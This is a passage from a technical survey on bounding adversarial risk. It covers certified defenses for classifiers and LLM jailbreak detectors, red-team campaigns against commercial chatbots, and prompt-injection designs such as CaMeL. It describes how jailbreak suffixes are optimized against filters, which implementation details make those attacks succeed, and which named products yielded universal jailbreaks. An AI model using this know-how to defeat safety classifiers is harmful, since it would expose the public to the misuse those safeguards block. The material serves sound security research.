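Even a correct proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, but real computers round. If the proven margin is tiny, rounding can push the actual margin below zero. Le and Cao cite a 2021 study in which Jia and Rinard found counterexamples to verified robustness claims and built networks to exploit rounding in verifiers. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which verification tools gave wrong verdicts in 3% of cases, and a competition in which the same verification gave different results on different hardware. Rounding is a smaller problem than the gap between certified and attacked accuracy, and verifiers can avoid it by rounding every bound in the cautious direction. If a verifier doesn't do this, developers who rely on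 its certificates should check that it models the arithmetic of the hardware in use.

A verifier can also certify a wrong answer, and Le and Cao's figures include such certificates. Their Mars networks were about 84% accurate, and at the smallest budget the verifier certified 77.3% of the images on average. If those included every misclassified image, only about 61% of all images were both certified and correctly classified. Melis and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using certified accuracy, which counts only images that meet both conditions.

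A certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. If the threat model allows changes that turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a certificate for "cat" guarantees that the classifier will label some pictures of dogs as cats. This is unlikely when each pixel can change by at most 8/255, but it matters for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Language models from both sides

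Chen and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far to bound the robustness of language-model defenses with both attacks and proofs. Their attack, I²-GCG, adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. It improves the suffix by trying out replacement tokens, without using gradients. They tested it on 50 harmful requests and three open models with several defenses:

- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable.
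- ICD puts examples of refusals into the prompt.
- Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly.
- PAT adds a protective text found by optimization.
- Random masking, random token replacement and SmoothLLM, which changes random characters, are the randomized defenses.

The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3-8B refused. The attacker optimized the suffix against the undefended model in the first column and against the whole defended system in the second.

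| Defense | Refused, attack on the undefended model | Refused, attack on the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| ICD | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 98% | 0% |
| PAT | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Not reported | 64% |

The other two models gave similar results. Under the stronger attack, the deterministic defenses had refusal rates of at most 2%, while the randomized defenses kept rates between 62% and 88%.

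The attack's success depended heavily on how it was carried out. Against the perplexity filter on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with 100 steps and 99.3% with 500. With 100 steps, the rate fell to 8.0% when the attacker left the filter out of the optimization. It fell to 9.3% when the attacker did not ensure that the model would split the finished text into the same tokens as during the search. A tester who overlooked either detail would have measured robustness above 90%, even though the defense has almost none.

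Chen and colleagues do not believe the high robustness figures for the randomized defenses. Twenty tokens are enough to ask why a request is dangerous, which could make the request look harmless to a detector. They therefore expect that true robustness is low and that the randomness hindered the search for attacks. This is plausible, though they did not find the missing attacks. The results also depend on a judge that checks for a fixed list of refusal phrases. It counts a rambling answer without such a phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. We can therefore infer from the figures near 0% that the models stopped refusing, but not how often they gave useful help.

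### What the proof covers

The proofs of Chen and colleagues concern a safety detector, a language model with instructions to decide whether a request is harmful. The smoothed detector judges many noisy copies of the request and flags it if the share of "harmful" verdicts reaches a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability $\beta$, and the attacker replaces $d$ tokens. A noisy copy is unaffected if the noise happens to mask all $d$ of them, which has probability $\beta^d$. In the worst case the verdict changes on every other copy. If the detector originally called a share $p$ of the copies harmful, then after the attack this share is still at least

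$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and two replaced tokens, even a detector that is right on every copy has a guaranteed share of only 1%, and a majority vote would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues get a certificate by setting $\tau$ at 0.000046, so that 46 "harmful" verdicts in a million copies are enough to flag a request. Four replaced tokens leave a guaranteed share of up to 0.0001, which is above this threshold, but five leave at most 0.00001, so no request can have a certified radius above four with this kind of noise.

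The average radius for a GPT-4o detector was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six representative results with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

The low threshold makes the detector hard to use, because a harmless request must draw almost no "harmful" verdicts, however badly the noise garbles it. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts, but they say this does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. Running the detector also takes a lot of computation. A request exactly at the threshold draws one "harmful" verdict in about 22,000 copies, so applying the rule would mean judging tens of thousands of copies of each request. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request to compute their certificates, each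 with 99% confidence. Across 50 independent requests, the chance that at least one certificate is invalid could be as high as 39%.

The attacks and the proofs bound different quantities. The attack experiments measured refusals by complete systems facing a 20-token suffix, while the proofs concern a detector facing about two replaced tokens. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues appended padding to each request and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With $\beta=0.25$, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. Both averages are well short of 20, and they cover replacements within the padded text, not an inserted suffix, whatever its length.

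At $\beta=1$ the radius in this test becomes infinite, because the noise destroys everything after the tenth token. The detector's output then depends only on the first ten tokens, so no suffix can change it, even one that makes the request harmless.

Chen and colleagues use a similar observation to estimate how large a radius could sensibly be. They marked the tokens that make each request harmful and found that, on average, changing up to 2.12 tokens could not remove the harmful meaning. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is close to this limit, so a much larger radius would have to cover harmless text. But an attacker can also paraphrase a whole request, which changes nearly every token. A limit on the number of changed tokens therefore excludes most paraphrases, even though it allows some changes that alter the meaning.

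Longer requests leave more room for improvement. Repeating each request five times raised the limit from meaning to 14.60 tokens, but the Llama-3-8B certificate with random replacement and $\beta=0.25$ reached only 6.62. Noise applied without regard to meaning sometimes erases every important word, which limits the share $p$ and therefore the radius. With this noise, even a perfect detector's average radius on the repeated requests could not have exceeded about 7.96 tokens.

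Other certificates for text cover insertions and deletions, which Chen and colleagues leave out. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths text classifiers by deleting random tokens. After enough deletions, a text and an edited version of it are often reduced to the same fragment, which the classifier must label the same way. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain recognizable, so the method adjusts the deletion rate to the length. In some cases it increased the number of texts covered by a typical certificate by 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 10 million ways to replace a single token, so this increase corresponds to only about five more edits.

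### Erase-and-check

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defense with a simpler guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the received text and on 20 shortened versions, each with one more token cut from the end, and rejects the request if the filter flags any of them. One of these texts is the original harmful request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have caught that request on its own. If the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check provably catches at least 95% of them after an attacker adds any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

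The proof is sound and needs no knowledge of how the filter works, but it assumes that the attacker starts from a request the filter recognizes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words or splits it into innocent-looking questions. It also doesn't cover suffixes longer than the certified length. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG succeeded against erase-and-check 12.4% of the time. Either of these limits could explain that result without any error in the proof, as could a filter that misses some plain requests.

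Every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance of flagging harmless text, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless requests. Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere requires many more checks. For a received text of 30 tokens with up to three insertions, the filter would have to examine 4,526 versions.

### Jailbreak certificates from 2026

Cheng and colleagues claim a far larger radius than Chen and colleagues do. Their system shows the model only a random selection of the user's tokens and decides whether to refuse by majority vote over many such selections. At the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens under GCG.

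The paper's proof does not support its theorem. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a selection contains none of the changed tokens. At worst, the attacker can move a share $1-\rho$ of the votes from the winning answer to the other. The winner's lead must therefore exceed $2(1-\rho)$, which is the condition the proof reaches. But the theorem and the algorithm require a lead of only $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by 1.

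If the system keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes just one, 70% of the selections contain the changed token, so $\rho=0.3$. The proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead can never exceed 1. Selections that the attacker may control make up 70% of the vote and can outvote the rest, so the correct certified radius at this setting is zero. Keeping only 10% of the tokens would allow a valid certificate for up to about six changes, but the paper reports that the model scores only 34.2% on a standard knowledge test at that setting, compared with 67.9% at the recommended one.

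Even the mistaken formula can't produce the reported average. If the system keeps 70% of the tokens, a unanimous vote over 100,000 selections would give a radius of at most seven tokens at 99.9% confidence. The paper's measured results, such as a 1.2% success rate for GCG, may still be accurate, but they are not certificates.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to whole conversations. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in every turn, whatever the attacker writes, it stays safe through ten turns with probability at least $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Liu and colleagues improve on this bound by grouping similar conversation states and multiplying separate safety rates for staying within a group and moving between groups. For GPT-4o, they report certified safety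 probabilities of 55% over five turns and 32% over ten.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate is a true minimum over everything the attacker may write. Liu and colleagues allow up to five character edits to a reference message, and there are over 20 trillion ways to replace exactly five letters in a 50-letter message. They estimate the rates from 100 samples per group, which measures how the model does on typical edits but could easily miss the worst ones. They also give conditions under which one of the required properties can be proved, but they acknowledge that these conditions fail in many practical settings, and they estimate that property by sampling too.

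In every test, the models stayed safe at rates above the certified probabilities, and Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation. One test was modeled on Crescendo, an attack that leads a conversation step by step toward a forbidden request. But they used fixed templates instead of an attacker that adapts to the answers, which they acknowledge makes the attack weaker. Surviving such attacks cannot make up for the missing minimum.

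## What tests of deployed systems can and cannot show

None of these certificates covers a commercial chatbot with all its filters and monitors. Developers and governments test such products with red teams, people who attack a system to find weaknesses before criminals do. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. One contest offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

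### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block answers about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten test questions (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though some participants did obtain harmful information. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did.

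One participant seemed to succeed only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Even a proof that the classifier was perfect would not have covered this error, which is a good reason to test whole systems.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report campaigns against four later systems, each with a set of target questions. They count an attack as high-risk if it gets more than five questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

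| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

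The production version had one high-risk failure in about 1,736 hours of attacks, and it flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust of the four, though it may be. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would include 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none and about a 32% chance of no attack that got every question answered. These figures assume the attempts are independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the campaigns did not all use the same questions.

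Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system in the third row without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a red team that works with developers to find and fix weaknesses. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. UKTN (2025) reports that the time required rose from minutes to several hours, and that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.

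The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on the subject of the request as well as the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The talk attributes the gains to targeted spending on safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. A developer who reports only the five hours is therefore describing the best-protected part of the product.

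In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. As with the Go programs, that time is only an upper limit on the effort an attack needs, and anyone who obtains a finished jailbreak can use it almost immediately.

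### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says none of them found a universal jailbreak for the model's hacking abilities. But within three days of the release, the US government restricted access by nationality because Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.

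Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Access returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks from the security firm 0DIN's collection of known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

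These results are consistent, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal. If the loss is 1 for any forbidden answer, every narrow jailbreak adds to the adversarial risk. A developer who cares mainly about the worst misuse can weight the loss by severity instead. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale is reasonable, but a company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to understate their severity.

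Products also change after testing. On August 7, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier causes about 85% fewer interruptions and still generally catches dangerous requests. Red-team testing of the old classifier is only indirect evidence about the new one.

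### The same attacks on four products

Most campaigns test one company's product, so their results are hard to compare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on four products in the summer of 2026. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking.

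| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The failures of Grok and Gemini are conclusive for the versions tested. They are unlikely to be scoring errors, because the automated judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers when checked against human ratings. The judges also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts may be too low. Some products are weaker still. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field.

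The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. If the 1,000 combinations were a fair sample, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. But there are over 100 million combinations, so that could still include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The study also left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as the UK institute's automated technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, says the $14,000 estimate "is not a certificate of safety."

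### What finding nothing implies

The 0.3% comes from a standard calculation. If a system fails each independent trial with probability $p$, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$ and $n=3{,}000$ this is about 5%, so passing all 3,000 trials gives a 95% confidence limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, as with the 3,000 random images earlier. In general the limit is about $3/n$.

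This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and even then it gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attacker with 1,000 independent tries at a 0.1% chance succeeds with probability

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing that only rules out failure rates above 0.1% could therefore pass a system that an attacker would probably break with as many attempts as the tester made.

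An average success rate of 0.1% can also describe very different systems. Every prompt might have a 0.1% chance of working, or one prompt in 1,000 might work every time, so that an attacker who finds it can reuse it and always succeed. The choice of prompts can therefore matter a lot. In the FAR.AI results, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, compared with 46% of the expert's.

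The formula does not apply to red-team attempts, because they are not random draws. A campaign in which every attempt fails is still useful evidence about attackers who resemble the participants in skill, tools and patience. If 400 well-paid people fail for thousands of hours, a casual user will probably fail too. Their failure is much weaker evidence about a government laboratory, or about an attacker with next year's AI models.

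### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who tests a model on thousands of requests may have to release it to users who send billions. Several researchers have tried to extrapolate from tests of the smaller size to use at the larger scale.

One method uses the repeated attempts of the Best-of-N attack. Hughes and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the share $S$ of requests on which at least one of $N$ tries succeeds roughly follows a power law:

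$$-\ln S(N)=a\,N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a smaller test. Suppose an attack works on 10% of requests after 100 tries and 25% after 1,000. The left side falls from 2.30 to 1.39, a factor of 0.60. Another tenfold increase in tries multiplies it by 0.60 again, giving a success rate of 43% after 10,000 tries. In the experiments, forecasts for 10,000 tries based on 1,000 were off by about five percentage points on average. But an automated judge counted the successes, so false alarms may have inflated the counts.

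*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates across different queries. Each query has some probability of producing a given bad behavior, which can be far too small to show up in a few samples. If the behavior is a specific text, a tester can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities. The researchers used extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums such as record floods, to predict the highest probability in a large sample of queries from the highest probabilities in a smaller one. Their formula implies the same power law as before, with the highest probability in place of $S$ and the number of queries in place of $N$.

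For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives −2.7, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and most forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that accurate can warn a developer of a coming problem, but they are too rough to certify that there won't be one.

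In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied small transformers in which they could measure the probability of a rare output by brute force, running about 4 billion random inputs through each model. They then tested how well other methods could estimate that probability from about 65,000 inputs. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so a random sample of that size would usually not have produced the output.

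Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare output is common and then corrects for the bias. Suppose a model fails only on one particular sequence of three words, and each word is drawn at random from a list of 1,000, so the failure rate is one in a billion. A search might find a distribution that gives each correct word a 10% chance. Failures then occur once in 1,000 draws on average, and each gets a weight of $(0.001/0.1)^3$, or one in a million. Multiplying the new failure rate by this weight gives the correct rate of one in a billion. Importance sampling did better than fitting a curve to the model's internal scores and extending it, and both did better than plain sampling. But if the search misses a whole class of failures, the estimate will usually be too low, just as a weak attack gives too low a figure for adversarial risk.

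All these forecasts assume that future inputs will come from the distribution the tester sampled or specified, but an adaptive attacker changes that distribution. In the three-word example, the failure rate is one in a billion for random inputs but 100% for an attacker who knows the words. The forecasts also assume that a trend will continue. If a new kind of attack exploits a weakness that none of the sampled queries probed, the earlier data contain no evidence of it.

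### Official judgments

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a hacker types database commands into a web form, for example. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of tokens and has no such boundary, so David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection. The post tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it, and suggests not using a language model where an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

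This is an expert's opinion about how current models work, and no theorem rules out a model that reliably separates instructions from data. The opinion is consistent with the NIST survey's finding that many defenses lack guarantees. Anthropic also writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model, even though it has a commercial interest in sounding confident.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats single safeguards as fallible and favors using several layers. In 2025, three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

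How much extra layers of defense help depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. If each of three filters stops 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if the same attacks fool all three, one in ten does. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that fool all three, so multiplying the failure rates from separate tests can make a layered system look much safer than it is.

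### The case that most applications can do without robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should put accuracy first. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the model usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs. Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how often attackers strike and how much a successful attack costs.

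Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost through robust training. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

$$z<Ap$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a defense must lower its accuracy on unattacked inputs by less than 0.95 percentage points to be worthwhile. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison were 7.6 points less accurate on average than ordinary models of similar design. For a loss of that size to be worthwhile, about 8% of inputs would have to be attacked.

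The answer changes if successful attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may disappear abroad, whereas an honest borrower would repay it. By their formula, if a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, a robust model is worth having even if it is up to 8.7 points less accurate.

This argument is convincing for many internal tools that no outsider can reach. But it assumes that the attack rate $p$ is fixed. A fraudster who discovers an application that always gets approved will send it again and tell others, so a rate measured before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterward. The calculation also compares average costs, which is the wrong comparison if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

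### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model where possible, and David C gives similar advice for prompt injection. Ordinary software should limit what the model can do, so that an attacker gains little by fooling it. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools that a stranger is allowed to use.

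*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a more elaborate design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to the colleague whose address is in the meeting notes.

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, fetch the budget, send the email.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so hidden instructions in the notes can at most make it return a wrong value.
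3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action it checks a security policy, such as a rule that budgets may go only to employees.

An attacker who controls the notes cannot add a step that deletes the user's files, however persuasive the hidden text is. If the attacker substitutes an outside address of theirs, the policy blocks the email. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker fools the second model every time, so they do not depend on how many attacks the designers tried. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense.

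The guarantees cover actions and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the agent reports. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, hidden text can still make the summary false. The attacker in the example could also substitute another employee's address, which the policy would allow. A stricter policy could require the user to approve each recipient, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them. CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

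## What a proven bound on adversarial risk must establish

CaMeL's guarantees hold against every attack on the notes because its designers stated what the attacker controls and which actions the software must block. A proven bound on adversarial risk needs an equally exact threat model. It also needs a defined population of inputs, because it is a claim about how often a system fails. The other requirements depend on whether the bound is an upper or a lower bound.

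### Lower bounds for one model

To prove that a model's risk is at least some figure, a tester needs altered inputs that the threat model allows and the deployed model gets wrong. Altered images are best saved as ordinary files and reloaded before checking, because rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo an attack.

The original inputs have to be a random sample from the population the claim covers, and the tester has to state a confidence level. The tester can try any number of attacks without the statistical correction usually required when someone tries many methods and reports the best result. Every broken image has a verified adversarial example, however long the search took, so the number of broken images can never exceed the number that have one.

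Choosing among defenses does require a correction, because the best of 20 may have been lucky on that sample. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing the instructions of a guardrail, a language model that decides whether an input is an attack. The method puts an upper bound on the share of attacks each candidate misses, and divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. If a single candidate catches all of 1,000 random attacks, its miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If it was one of 20 candidates, the bound is 0.6%. Both bounds apply only to attacks from the same source as the sample.

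### From 1,000 images to the population

In the earlier example, a classifier fails on between 430 and 650 of 1,000 images, with 220 undecided, but another random 1,000 would give slightly different counts. The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, allows for this without approximation. Its lower limit is the risk at which 430 or more failures would have a 5% chance. Its upper limit is the risk at which 650 or fewer would have a 5% chance:

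$$\sum_{k=430}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}p_{\text{low}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{1000-k}=0.05,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{650}\binom{1000}{k}p_{\text{high}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{1000-k}=0.05$$

The solutions, 0.404 and 0.675, are the lower and upper limits on the population's adversarial risk. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

Sampling error accounts for only about 0.05 of the range's 0.27 width. The other 0.22 comes from the undecided images, which would make up about the same share of a larger sample. The table compares the effect of a larger sample with that of better attacks and proofs that settle all 220 undecided images, half as vulnerable and half as robust.

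| Test | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, 22% undecided | 0.404 | 0.675 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 images, 22% undecided | 0.427 | 0.653 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 images, none undecided | 0.514 | 0.566 | 0.05 |

A developer with these results should spend money on better attacks and proofs before collecting more images.

### Upper bounds for the system as deployed

An upper bound on adversarial risk needs a proof that covers every allowed change to the input and applies to the whole system that users reach. Suppose a product doubles the width and height of each image by repeating pixels, then passes the result to a certified classifier. Each pixel the attacker changes appears four times in the enlarged image, which doubles the Euclidean size of the change. A certified radius of 0.5 for the enlarged image therefore covers changes of only up to 0.25 to the original.

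The proof also has to match the computer's arithmetic. In the standard 64-bit format, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ comes to 0 when added from left to right, because the format can't store $2^{53}+1$. In the order $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$, the result is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers in which sums like these switch on a hidden fault. One was 98.11% accurate when a graphics card processed images in batches of ten, but 0.11% accurate when the same card processed them one at a time.

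All eight verifiers in the study caught the fault in that classifier, but all eight missed the faults in two others. One fault depended on the precision of the arithmetic, and the other on a rare order of addition that never occurred in the eight hardware and software setups that Szász and colleagues tried. The usual precaution is to round every bound in the cautious direction, but this is sure to work only if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. The danger is much smaller for a network that hasn't been sabotaged, but a developer who wants a strict proof still has to fix the hardware, software and batch size, and verify that exact computation.

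With randomized smoothing, the bound also has to allow for invalid certificates. If each image has a 0.1% chance of getting one, then at most four certificates among 1,000 images are invalid, with a probability of about 99.6%. Raising the count of uncertified images from 650 to 654 covers these four, which moves the upper limit from 0.675 to 0.679 and lowers the confidence by 0.4 percentage points. The number of votes also has to be large enough. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that five unanimous votes, one short of the minimum, are too few to prove at the usual 95% level that most noisy copies would get the same label.

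Certified risk is an upper bound only because testers know the correct labels of the test images. Once a model is deployed, nobody knows the correct label of an incoming image. Cullen and colleagues note that an adversarial example can itself be certified, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is unaltered. They also advise keeping certificates private, because attackers who see them learn where not to search.

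### Lower bounds for every classifier

A lower bound on the risk of all classifiers needs checkable assumptions about the data. Nobody can check the unit-cube theorem's density assumption for photographs, but a computer can find every conflicting pair in a set of labeled images.

If the $n$ images are a random sample, their minimum risk $\hat L^*_n$ also gives a bound for the population. The best classifier for the population can't do better on the sample than the sample's own minimum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, its risk on the sample is unlikely to be much higher than its true risk. With 95% confidence,

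$$L^*\ge \hat L^*_n-\frac{1.22}{\sqrt n}$$

A minimum of 0.10 on 10,000 images would prove that no classifier can have a risk below about 0.088. For CIFAR-10, the minimum on the training images is zero at the usual budgets, so the formula gives no useful bound.

### The scenario-based method

The interval for the 1,000 images requires data not used in training. When data are scarce, a developer may want to train on all of them and still get a bound. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that treats each training example as a random scenario. Its main application is support vector regression, which predicts a number by fitting a band around a line or curve. A prediction fails if the true value lies outside the band.

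Around every example, they draw a region containing all the points that an attacker may substitute for it. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new example's region extends beyond the band. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the band to the training examples, or to a few points from each example's region for extra robustness.
2. Count the examples whose regions extend beyond the band at any point.
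3. Add any other examples with a fitted point exactly on the edge. These hold the band in place, whereas removing an example well inside it would change nothing.
4. Convert the total $s$ into a lower and an upper limit on the risk. As the number of examples $N$ grows, both limits approach $s/N$.

In a simulation with 500 examples, $s$ was 24 for an ordinary band, which put the adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11% with 99.99% confidence. Fitting the band to five points per region made it 13% wider, but reduced $s$ to 7 and the upper limit on the risk to 5.5%. Campi and colleagues also used 1,350 measurements from NASA flights of a scale-model aircraft. The risk limits were 4.8% to 12.0% for an ordinary band and 0.2% to 2.9% for a robust band, which was 18% wider.

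These bounds hold against an attacker who knows the finished band and has unlimited computing power, as long as the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data and the attacker moves each one only within its region. Step 2 also has to be exact. Campi and colleagues suggest checking a grid of points when an exact check is too hard, but a grid can miss a place where the region leaves the band, so the upper limit is no longer proven.

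The theorem requires a convex training problem, one in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. This excludes ordinary neural networks, though Campi and colleagues expect that later work can extend the method to non-convex problems.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

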